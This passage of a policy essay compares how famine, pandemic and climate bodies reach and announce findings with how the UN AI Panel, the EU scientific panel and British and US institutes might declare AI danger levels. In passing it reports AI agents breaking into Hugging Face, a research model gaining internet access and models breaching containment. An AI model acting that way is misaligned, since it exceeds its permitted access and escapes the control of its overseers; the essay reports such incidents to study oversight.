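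The UN AI Panel notes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It also does not show that people will lose control. In the climate panel's terms, the claim that they will should be rated "limited evidence" and given no likelihood. *Traditional Safety Measures are 'Unraveling' as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns* (Wright, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the probability "remains uncertain" but that the severity of such events calls for far more attention to managing the risk. Severity is a good reason to act on weak evidence, but it does not strengthen the evidence.

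## Who should make the determination, and what keeps them independent?

The UN AI Panel judged the Hugging Face breach largely from records that OpenAI had supplied. A government or company can influence a danger level by controlling such evidence, helping to choose the experts, paying for their work, editing what they write, or deciding whether and when the public hears about it. The older systems have had trouble with all five.

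### Choosing the experts

In 2009, the WHO kept the names of its H1N1 influenza Emergency Committee members secret, except the chair's, to protect them from lobbying. This meant outsiders could not check who was advising it. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *British Medical Journal* that three scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 advice on pandemic medicines had also done paid work for companies that made such medicines. The WHO had not published these interests, though the scientists had disclosed them elsewhere.

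The WHO named the committee's members that August, after the pandemic ended, and several had declared links to industry. The Fineberg committee found no wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. That seems right, because although anonymity may have spared the advisers some lobbying, it left the WHO with no good answer when the accusation came.

In *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*, Santana (2025) lists the members of the Famine Review Committee for four reviews between 2017 and 2025 and argues that naming them makes them accountable. Two people, Daniel Maxwell and Nicholas Haan, took part in all four. An IPC programme manager chaired or co-chaired each one, so the committee is not fully separate from the IPC, whose work it checks. Such a small, stable group probably applies the rules consistently, but it may also repeat its own mistakes.

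### Paying for the work

FEWS NET, the American famine forecaster, depended on the US government for funding. In December 2024 it warned of famine in northern Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel objected that the warning used an outdated population figure, and the government's aid agency asked FEWS NET to withdraw it, which it did.

The ambassador may have been right about the population, which was changing quickly as people fled. But when a scientific objection comes with a request from the funder, outsiders can't tell which one persuaded the analysts.

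A month later, a new US administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET's website went offline for months. The freeze interrupted famine warnings even though nothing suggests it was aimed at them, which is a good reason for any warning body to have several funders and money committed years ahead.

### Controlling the evidence

Government officials usually lead or help lead the IPC's country teams, so they have a say in which surveys count and what the analysts conclude. This helps because ministries hold much of the data and are more likely to act on a finding they helped reach. But those ministries may also have caused the hunger or failed to prevent it.

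Maxwell and Peter Hailey studied the politics of famine analysis in six countries, including Ethiopia, South Sudan and Yemen, and published a synthesis in 2020. They found that authorities had kept survey teams out, delayed results and pressured analysts. Aid agencies also censored themselves, because a government that dislikes a finding can expel them. Both researchers sit on the Famine Review Committee, so they know this pressure firsthand but also have an interest in defending the committee's role.

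The 2021 dispute over Tigray shows how hard it is to prove such interference. That June, analysts estimated that 353,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas were in catastrophe, the worst category for households. Ethiopia's government did not endorse the analysis, but the Famine Review Committee found it plausible and warned of a medium to high risk of famine in most scenarios. It added that whether the area had crossed the famine threshold was "beside the point", given the suffering already evident.

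The IPC never classified Tigray as in famine. According to Santana, a former UN humanitarian chief blamed the Ethiopian government for blocking a declaration, while the IPC committee had too little evidence to confirm famine on the scale required. These explanations can both be true. Fighting and travel restrictions kept survey teams out of much of Tigray, and without enough data the experts could not make a finding for the government to overrule.

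Sudan's government tried to discredit the finding instead. In December 2024 it suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of unreliable reports that undermined the country's sovereignty. A day later the IPC published the committee's conclusion that famine was present in at least five areas and would probably reach five more. The protest did not stop publication because the committee did not need Sudan's consent. It could still make later findings harder, since surveyors need the government's permission to work in areas it holds.

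Restricting access was therefore more effective than denouncing a report. It also left less trace, because a government's denunciation draws attention to the report, while few people notice when a survey doesn't take place.

### Approving the text

The climate panel gives governments a formal role at the end of its process. Scientists write the long chapters, and governments do not edit them. The short summary goes through several more steps:

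1. The authors draft it, and governments send written comments.
2. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the revised draft one sentence at a time.
3. Smaller groups negotiate the sentences that delegates cannot agree on.
4. A sentence stays in only if no government maintains an objection and the authors confirm that it is consistent with the chapters.

Delegates can therefore weaken or delete a finding but cannot make the scientists accept a false one.

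In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive drafts of the summaries for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. They found that government review generally made the text longer, often by adding detail and explanation. This is reassuring, though some of the researchers had helped run one of the IPCC's working groups, so they were assessing a process they had managed.

Deletions matter more when they concern responsibility. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Some governments feared that rivals would use the groups in treaty negotiations to decide who should cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut almost three quarters of the text on that subject. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer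 people read.

Supporters of approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings, since a minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegate accepted. The evidence for this is mixed. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" that report. Approving the summary had not made these four governments support the report, but they had not withdrawn their approval, and other countries could still quote the text.

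### Making the announcement

At the WHO, the Director-General alone has the power to declare an international health emergency. When the Emergency Committee on mpox met on 21 July 2022, six members favoured a declaration and nine opposed it. Tedros, the Director-General, declared an emergency two days later, when countries had reported five deaths and more than 16,000 cases.

The committee members mostly agreed on the facts. Those who favoured declaring an emergency pointed to the disease's rapid spread in countries where it had been rare, and to the chance of stopping it early. Those against noted that few patients were seriously ill, that nearly all the cases were among men who have sex with men, and that a declaration might increase stigma. Choosing between these arguments depended on the purpose of declaring an emergency, which more research on the virus could not determine.

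The WHO published both sets of reasons, and everyone knew who had made the decision. This is a reasonable way to handle a split among experts, but it offers little protection against a Director-General who is too timid or too eager, because the committee can only advise.

### The UN AI Panel

None of the AI bodies has formal power to declare that a system has reached a danger level, but several could supply the finding.

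The UN AI Panel has the broadest membership. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General drew up. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's reported links to a large state-owned bank as a possible conflict of interest.

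Britain supported the appointments to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and urged its members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements. The panel's July report describes a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but its account of the process does not explain how members settled disputes. Each member promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that promise does not cover a member's shares, consulting fees or hopes of a future job.

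*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written before the panel existed, recommended a stricter rule than the draft resolution, which required experts to disclose their interests. The proposal would have excluded anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main committee, though former employees could serve. Since many of the people who know the newest models best work for developers, it also included an industry advisory council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. This is a sensible compromise because the drafters can consult people from the companies without giving them a vote.

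The panel's listed donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. A UN university employs the staff who help with drafting, but they report to the panel on content. The UN does not review or approve the findings (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel therefore has more independent control of its text than its climate counterpart does.

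The panel's weakest point is its access to information. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a July press briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa said that developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, while everyone else gets what developers choose to share. The panel can assess published research, but that leaves out most of what a company knows about its unreleased models.

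The mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so the panel can study how AI might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon but not how it might help an army make one. This leaves out some of the most dangerous users, and anyone declaring a danger level based on the panel's work would have to state the omission.

The panel must also avoid prescribing policy. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, told reporters that recommendations would politicise its work, and that people who had seen "political wrangling" over the climate panel's summaries had advised a clean separation from policy. In their September brief, the members declined to predict a severe loss of control, so they gave governments no number to act on either.

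That separation is hard to maintain. In its July report, the panel calls a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation, and the UN created the panel. In September, two days after the UN released the panel's brief, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio had called on the Security Council to support licensing for the most advanced AI. Bengio had said in July that both co-chairs take part in policy debates outside the panel. They are entitled to, but a diplomat who hears a co-chair present findings and then ask for licensing the same week may not distinguish between the two roles.

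### Neutral wording can take sides

A text that makes no recommendations can still be slanted by how it defines its terms. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", and the EU AI Act describes systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but the panel's definition leaves out the people who set objectives and design the systems. Salvaggio argues that governments will repeat this omission in the policies they base on the report.

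The OECD had itself dropped "human-defined" in 2023, so the panel did not start the trend. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the panel elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. But the criticism fits a later text even better, the UN's September press release on the Hugging Face breach. It gives the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", without naming who overlooked them.

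Salvaggio's other argument, that warnings of catastrophe work as free advertising for AI companies, is less convincing. Some warnings may have that effect, but the same press release includes doubts about how developers train their agents, which does little to promote those companies.

The wording of a danger level declaration would matter even if it were factual and recommended no policy. "The system has reached level 4" sounds like a weather report, while "The company has built a level 4 system and given customers access to it" identifies someone who can act.

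### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel is less well known than the UN's but has more direct influence on regulators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel has one to three experts from each EU country and from each of a few associated countries. Members may not have conflicts of interest with AI developers, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

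The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, it may do so by simple majority if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, well below reasonable evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. A low standard suits an alert that, like a country's notification to the WHO, leads to an investigation rather than a public alarm. After the alert, the Commission may demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce the risk, or classify the model as having systemic risk.

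The Commission may do these things, but it does not have to. The panel also has to go through the Commission to get information. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission's AI Office to request information from a developer, but the Office can refuse. The experts could therefore suspect a danger and be unable to get the documents that would confirm it.

The alert system also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained full powers of investigation in August 2026. But there were no experts to send an alert until June 2026, so the Commission had no alert system for the first ten of those twelve months.

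The panel has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. An alert may have seemed unnecessary, because the AI Office was already investigating both companies by mid-October, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Alerts would be more useful for a danger that regulators had missed or preferred to ignore, and nobody has yet seen how the system handles such a case.

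The AI Office may also lack the staff to follow up. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament published an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories said that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

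### The British and American institutes

Unlike the UN AI Panel, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have staff who test models themselves. The British institute is part of the science and technology ministry, and CAISI is part of a standards agency in the Department of Commerce, so political leaders can change the institutes' priorities. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their names.

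Both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the developers. A company that dislikes a result can give the testers less time with its next model, or none. In 2025, Google acknowledged to *Time* magazine that it gave the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model, too late for the institute's tests to affect the decision to release it.

Voluntary access also affects which models the public hears about. In September 2025, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. CAISI did not need permission because anyone could download the models. The US commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but if an institute can freely examine foreign models and needs consent to examine the leading domestic ones,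 its record will be lopsided even if its scientists are fair.

| | UN AI Panel | EU scientific panel | British and US institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission, after an open call | Government, as employer |
| Who pays | A few governments and a foundation | European Commission | Their own governments |
| Access to company information | What developers publish or share | Requests through the AI Office, which may refuse | Voluntary agreements |
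| Who approves the findings | The panel | The panel | The institute, within a ministry or department |
| What follows a finding | Discussion between governments | The Commission may investigate | The developer or government decides |

None of these bodies can demand access to a developer's model on its own authority. The EU comes closest, because the Commission has been able to require access since August 2026, but its experts cannot use that power without the AI Office.

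### Should governments approve the findings?

The best argument for having governments approve the findings is that they will have to act on them. The United States is home to many of the leading developers, but its delegate objected to how the UN AI Panel was set up and voted against appointing its members. US officials can dismiss the panel's reports as other people's opinions. If they had negotiated the text, they would at least have had to state which findings they disputed.

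Morse and colleagues proposed a form of approval that no single country could block. A council of 40 governments would vote on the experts' annual report. Any government could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. They argued that this would be quicker than seeking consensus and would suit a field that needs a report every year.

The dissenting footnotes are a good idea because they would show readers exactly who disagreed with what, whereas consensus tends to hide disagreement behind vaguer wording. The voting rule is riskier because it would let 27 governments overrule the experts on a point of fact, and 14 block the whole report. The climate panel's authors, by contrast, can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters.

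Government approval would also delay publication. The UN AI Panel published its first report about three months after its first meeting, and its brief on the Hugging Face breach ten weeks after the attack. Even a short round of government comments and negotiation could have doubled those times.

A second negotiation, between governments, would probably make the findings more cautious too. The text of the July report was already a compromise. Ressa described it as "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Forty experts from 37 countries had removed or softened what some of them could not accept. In the report itself, the panel claims less agreement than Ressa did, calling the result a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point.

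Independent experts also need limits. In South Sudan in 2017, the famine committee endorsed a famine finding that did not fully meet the IPC's minimum evidence requirements, because its members judged the evidence sufficient. Their decision probably helped hungry people, but biased or mistaken experts could also use the power to set rules aside in an emergency. It is fair to require experts who use this power to publish the rule, the exception and their reasons, as the committee did.

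On balance, governments should have no veto over a finding about a particular AI model. Such a finding may have to come within days, and it is likely to embarrass a company that some government wants to protect. The case for government approval is stronger for a broad annual report, where a few weeks' delay does little harm and support from ministries matters more.

### Separating the finding from the declaration

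Governments can still decide whether to issue a declaration. The older systems and the EU divide the work in different ways.

When one person both makes the determination and declares it, as at the WHO, the decision is fast and the public knows whom to blame. On the famine scale, experts publish their finding separately from the declaration, so it stays public even if the government says nothing, as happened in Sudan. In the EU, experts' suspicion about an AI model becomes a determination only if the Commission acts on it.

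The famine arrangement is the best model for AI, because the people who make the technical finding are not the ones who would face its political consequences. Experts would publish their finding without needing anyone's permission. A minister or regulator would then either officially declare the danger level or publish reasons for refusing. Officials could have good reasons to refuse, such as a flaw in the tests or secret evidence the experts had not seen. Readers could compare those reasons with the experts' finding.

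The experts' funding and access also need protection. If their funding depended on the minister, they might hesitate to publish. If the developer could refuse them access, it could prevent a finding without disputing one, as the restrictions in Tigray did. A legal right to test models is therefore more useful to the experts than a guarantee that nobody will edit their report.

Some governments want a new international body for this kind of work. Finland and Norway lead an AI safety monitoring initiative, which 20 other countries have signed and the EU has backed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI. Without US support, such a body would have to rely on models that companies released in member countries or agreed to share, so it would often see them later than the developers'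 staff and the US government did.

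## When should a danger level be declared, and what should follow?

A body that gets its evidence late will also warn late, but early evidence is not enough. Before several disasters, experts gave timely warnings, but officials took weeks or months to declare an emergency, and governments took even longer to act.

### Three late declarations

| Crisis | Early warnings | Declaration | Deaths before the declaration | Total deaths |
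|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine in Somalia | From August 2010 | 20 July 2011 | About 120,000 | About 258,000 |
| Ebola in West Africa | From March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 961 recorded | More than 11,300 recorded |
| COVID-19 | From early January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 170 recorded in China | More than 7 million recorded |

The total for Somalia comes from Checchi and Robinson (2013). *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* estimated deaths above the normal number between October 2010 and April 2012, using about 200 household surveys and a statistical model for the places and months without surveys. The total depends on how many people would have died anyway, and different assumptions about that number gave totals as low as 143,000.

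About half of the victims of Somalia's 2011 famine probably died before the UN declared it. Mmegi's *Somali femine killed 260 000* reports that an official of the UN's food agency told the BBC this. Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) puts the number at about 120,000, or 47 per cent of the total. The monthly figures make this plausible. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) reports about 30,000 extra deaths a month between May and August 2011, which implies about 80,000 deaths between 1 May and the declaration on 20 July. The other 40,000 would have died as the death rate climbed from October to April.

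Analysts issued warnings for 11 months before the declaration, including a specific warning of famine in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). But Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, point out that aid agencies did not expand their work until the declaration, and mostly blame politics for the delay. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled the worst-hit areas and banned the World Food Programme, which had already suspended its work there. Agencies feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism laws if aid reached the group. They did not even increase their appeal for money, because they thought it unrealistic to expect donors to pay.

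An earlier declaration would probably still have saved many lives, because the July declaration brought a large international response despite these obstacles. The number is impossible to say because, as *Facing famine* notes, the rains also returned and food prices fell. Checchi and Robinson suggest a simpler improvement, holding the year's first round of surveys between February and April instead of in June and July.

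Somalia came close to famine again in 2017, and this time donors increased aid without waiting for a declaration. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* estimates about 45,000 extra deaths in 2017 and 2018. Earlier aid very likely explains part of the lower death toll, but not all of it, because the two droughts differed.

In the West African Ebola outbreak, the WHO waited more than four months after the first reports before it declared an international health emergency. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had said in June that the disease was out of control. Yet fewer than 9 per cent of the recorded deaths came before the declaration, compared with about half in Somalia. An epidemic can grow exponentially, so a delay may lead to many later deaths even if few people die during it. A panel that reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 found the delay unjustifiable.

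The delay before the declaration was much shorter for COVID-19. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international health emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before the Director-General declared one. The Panel was harsher about the response that followed, calling February a "lost month" because most governments did little until March, when many already had widespread cases.

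If cases double every five days, they triple in eight days but grow almost 300-fold in the 41 days from the declaration to 11 March, when the WHO first called COVID-19 a pandemic. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the review, accepted in *World could have prevented COVID-19 catastrophe* that even with an earlier declaration, "we might still have ended up in the same place", given how little countries did.

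The review gives two reasons why governments waited. They did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the consequences were uncertain, waiting looked less burdensome than acting. Some governments acted early to buy time while they learned more, and they fared much better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, was backing vaccine candidates by 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. It did not need a declaration because it already had the money and the authority.

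The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response also thought the WHO should have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people, rather than saying only that this was possible. The panel argued that officials should presume such spread for a new respiratory virus until evidence shows otherwise. This precaution would be well founded, because many earlier respiratory viruses had spread that way.

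### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful early warning can look wrong afterwards. The IPC Famine Review Committee describes a recurring cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies led to more hunger and disease, and the IPC issued an alert or an analysis showing worsening conditions. More supplies then usually entered, and malnutrition eased slightly, moving away from the famine thresholds. A few months later, supplies fell and the cycle began again.

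The dates fit this account. *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* (Welsh, Alterman and Virzi, 2025) reports that the IPC warned in March 2024 that famine was imminent, and that a surge in aid from May to August brought some relief. Aid declined later that year, and Israel imposed a blockade in March 2025. The IPC issued another alert on 29 July. Supplies increased in early August, but the committee found that month that the area around Gaza City was already in famine by then.

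The committee argues that if a projection leads people to prevent a famine, it should count as effective rather than inaccurate. That is reasonable, but it could also excuse any failed forecast. A fair assessment would check whether each projection's assumptions held. In Gaza, these mostly concerned the intensity of the fighting and the amount of supplies. If both went as assumed and no famine followed, the projection was wrong, but if more supplies arrived than assumed, the outcome cannot show whether it was right. The warning deserves credit only if there is evidence that it helped bring in the extra supplies, and their arrival after the warning is only weak evidence of that.

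A simple count of hits and misses can therefore be unfair to a good forecaster. Suppose analysts warn of famine in ten places, and six would have had a famine without aid. Aid prevents four of those famines, so only two occur. The analysts appear to have been wrong eight times out of ten, when they were wrong four times. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody can observe how many famines would have occurred without aid.

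The cycle in Gaza raises a more troubling possibility, that whoever controls the crossings into a territory could in principle respond to each alert with just enough food to avoid a famine finding. People would then stay extremely hungry for years without anyone declaring a famine. Attaching consequences to lower thresholds would make this harder to do.

The famine warning for Baidoa in Somalia ended differently. IPC's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026), published in September, projected that nearly 26,000 displaced people there would be in catastrophe between October and December. It added that the displaced population faced a risk of famine if El Niño brought more severe flooding and displacement than expected. The IPC withdrew the warning in November because the worst case had not happened and was unlikely to before the end of the year, according to allAfrica's *Famine Risk Decreases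 in Baidoa* (2026).

The IPC did not credit aid with this change, so there is no good reason to call the warning self-defeating. It was not clearly a false alarm either, because analysts had warned of famine only if the floods came. They stated this condition in advance, so everyone could see why the warning ended.

### A rule for acting before certainty

Waiting for certainty and reacting to every rumour are both harmful. A simple calculation gives the probability a danger must reach before acting makes sense. It extends the earlier formula for raising an alarm by separating the cost of the response from the damage a false alarm does to credibility.

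Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting costs *C* in either case and, if the danger is real, prevents a loss *L*. If the danger is not real, the false alarm costs a further *F* in lost credibility. The expected costs are:

- Acting: *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*
- Waiting: *p* × *L*

Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives *p* × (*L* + *F*) > *C* + *F*, and therefore:

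*p* > (*C* + *F*) / (*L* + *F*)

Suppose a response costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, and a false alarm damages credibility by the equivalent of 4. The cut-off probability for acting is then 5/54, or about 9 per cent. If false alarms did no damage to credibility, it would be 1/50, or 2 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5. The expected loss from acting is 4.8 with the damage to credibility and 1 without it, so that damage is the only reason to wait.

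People who work on famine take the risk of a false alarm seriously. Luca Russo of the UN's food agency, who chaired the IPC's steering committee, told Devex that declaring a famine where there was none was "the worst thing", because people would not listen next time. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that the word "famine" draws resources away from other places. A false alarm can therefore immediately hurt hungry people elsewhere.

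But officials can reduce the penalty. Astronomers tell the public in advance that most of the asteroids they warn about will not hit Earth, and the IPC stated the condition its Baidoa warning depended on. Neither method takes much money or effort. In the example, removing the penalty would let officials act at less than a quarter of the previous probability, without any better evidence.

The rule needs a single probability, and for new dangers there may be no good one. If one forecaster puts the chance at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, the average is about 2.6 per cent. That is enough to act if *F* is zero and far too little if *F* is 4. The average also hides that the forecasters disagree by a factor of 50, which may be the most important thing for a minister to know.

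The rule also assumes that *L* stays the same while officials wait. In Somalia about half the deaths happened before the declaration, so at most half the loss was still preventable. If *L* falls from 50 to 25, the cut-off rises from 9 to 17 per cent. Delay therefore weakens the case for acting, and officials who keep waiting for more evidence may get each new piece too late for it to justify a response.

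Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula, which treats a loss of 50 as fifty losses of 1. A country can recover from wasted aid or a delayed product more fully than from mass death. Acting early also leaves more choices available, because a company can restart a paused training run but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. When the possible harm is permanent and the response is temporary, it makes sense to act at a lower probability than the formula gives.

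Finally, the formula compares one response with doing nothing, but officials usually have several options. If quiet preparation costs 0.1, prevents a loss of 10 and involves no public alarm, it is worthwhile once the probability reaches 1 per cent. A health ministry could order protective equipment at 1 per cent and close schools only at a much higher probability. For an AI developer, the equivalent of ordering equipment might be extra monitoring or earlier access for outside testers.

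### How fast the danger moves

A procedure must also be fast enough for the danger it covers. The Famine Review Committee published its 2025 finding on Gaza about 18 days after beginning its review. A climate assessment takes years, which is tolerable because global temperature changes little between reports.

AI changes much faster. The doubling time of four to seven months that the UN AI Panel cited for software tasks means between 12/7 and 12/4 doublings a year. The length of task that leading systems can complete would therefore grow between 3.3-fold and 8-fold:

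| Procedure | Time | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gaza famine review | 18 days | 6% | 11% |
| A slow famine analysis | 3 months | 35% | 68% |
| An annual report | 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |

Longer tasks are not the same as greater danger. But if the trend continues, which it may not, a review that takes 18 days would still describe roughly the current systems. Thorough outside testing can fit into that time, as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra also took 18 days from getting access to delivering the final report.

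Even 18 days is too slow for an incident in progress. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within about two days. Famine experts have a similar problem during wars. Arif Husain of the World Food Programme told Devex in 2023 that the famine scale needed a method that takes "hours and not weeks". Others replied that the slow, technical process protects famine findings from politics.

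Both concerns are legitimate, and a provisional finding can largely address them. A small group would announce within a day or two what it believed, how sure it was and when a full review would follow. The WHO did something similar in May 2026, when it issued its Ebola declaration before the expert committee met. People may remember the first announcement and miss the correction, so the group should give both the same prominence.

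### No declaration compels anyone to act

Even a fast and accurate declaration may change nothing, because neither a famine finding nor an international health emergency obliges governments to act.

Money does not automatically follow a warning either. On 12 October 2026 the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in parts of Sudan. By that day the WHO had received only 23 per cent of the $97.7 million it had requested for its work there, according to allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026). Donors had had no time to respond to the alert, so the shortfall does not show that it failed. But famine findings in Sudan had been in the news since 2024, and the WHO was still about $75 million short.

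A declaration works mainly by persuasion. It gives a sympathetic minister an argument to use with colleagues, and it makes inaction more embarrassing. This was enough to bring a large response after the declaration of famine in Somalia in July 2011, but not after the declaration of an international emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020.

### Automatic triggers

One option is to agree on the response in advance. Seal and Bailey suggested funds that release money when early warnings reach an agreed level, so agencies would not have to wait for politicians. The World Bank's attempt at a version of this for epidemics shows how such a trigger can fail.

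In 2017 the bank sold "pandemic bonds". Investors received high interest and agreed to lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions, in which case the money would go to poor countries. Together with related insurance contracts, the bonds covered up to $425 million.

The bonds' first serious test was the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. They paid nothing because the conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few. The bank paid about $60 million from a separate fund with looser rules.

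COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. No payment was possible until 12 weeks after the outbreak began. There also had to be enough deaths in more than one country, and cases in poorer countries had to be growing fast enough. In mid-April 2020, 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration, the firm that did the calculations confirmed that the outbreak qualified. The payment of about $196 million went to 64 countries, an average of roughly $3 million each. The bank dropped its plans for a second version.

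The bonds failed because of their conditions, not because they were automatic. Each added condition made a payment less likely, which suited investors, and most of the conditions measured harm that had already happened. A bond that pays only after deaths in two countries cannot fund efforts to stop the disease in the first. The exact thresholds also left officials no room to respond to an outbreak that was plainly dangerous but did not meet them.

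A better trigger would release money in stages. A small sum could follow a country's first notification, when it would do the most good and a false alarm would cost little. Larger sums could follow stronger evidence, and a committee could release money early if the numbers left out something important.

### OpenAI's pause

Discretionary action can be much faster. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to Axios, the company had also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August.

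No public body had declared that a model had crossed a threshold, and none had the authority to order a pause. OpenAI had the evidence, controlled the computers and could act at once. This is an advantage over famine response, where the experts who see the danger usually control neither the food nor the roads.

But the decision to restart was also OpenAI's. Outsiders could not judge whether 11 days was long enough, and they would have had no say if the company had decided not to pause at all. A competitor with the same evidence might have carried on. So a developer can act quickly without a public declaration, but this episode gives little reason to rely on every developer doing so.

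An automatic response makes most sense when it is cheap, easy to reverse and needed within minutes. For example, a training run can stop whenever a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, as OpenAI's now does. If the monitor was wrong, the company loses a few hours. Withdrawing a product that millions of people use is expensive and may harm some of them, so a person should make that decision and explain it publicly. For cases in between, a rule could impose a short automatic pause and require a named official to decide whether to extend it before it ends.

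### The cost of reaching a level

Attaching consequences to a danger level gives people a reason to avoid having it declared. Countries that fear travel bans, for instance, may be slow to report an outbreak.

AI developers have a similar reason to keep ratings low, since they tie safeguards to their own danger levels. Suppose a High rating would delay a release by two months and cost $200 million in sales, while the trial that might justify that rating costs $2 million. A company that expects a bad result can save $202 million by not running the trial. A law that imposed heavy penalties at a certain level would strengthen this incentive, and might leave the public knowing less about the danger.

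The "not ruled out" standard reverses the incentive. The model counts as High by default, so the company loses $200 million if it doesn't test. A $2 million trial is therefore worth paying for if the chance of a reassuring result is above 1 per cent. The company also has a strong reason to want an easy trial, so somebody else should design and run it.

Those who report honestly could also face milder consequences. A regulator could penalize a developer less for a danger it disclosed promptly than for one that outsiders discovered. Governments could promise money to a country that loses trade after reporting an outbreak. Such promises may attract a few exaggerated reports, but an investigator can usually dismiss an exaggerated report more easily than find a hidden danger.

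### Standing down

A warning that never ends loses its meaning, but officials who end one too soon may have to issue it again. The Baidoa case shows a sensible way to end a warning. The IPC named the event it feared, collected new data on food, nutrition, deaths and displacement, and withdrew the warning when the event had not happened.

It withdrew only the famine warning. Displaced people in Baidoa stayed in phase 4 (emergency), and the estimated number of Somalis in crisis or worse fell only from 5.4 million to 5.3 million. Nine days before the news, the ICRC's *Baidoa communities bear the cost of renewed fighting as El Niño looms* (2026) reported that recent fighting had driven more than 18,000 people from their homes and that they still faced a risk of flooding. The ICRC and the IPC can both be right, since a place can be in great danger without being close to famine. But a reader who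 saw only "famine risk recedes" could easily think the emergency was over.

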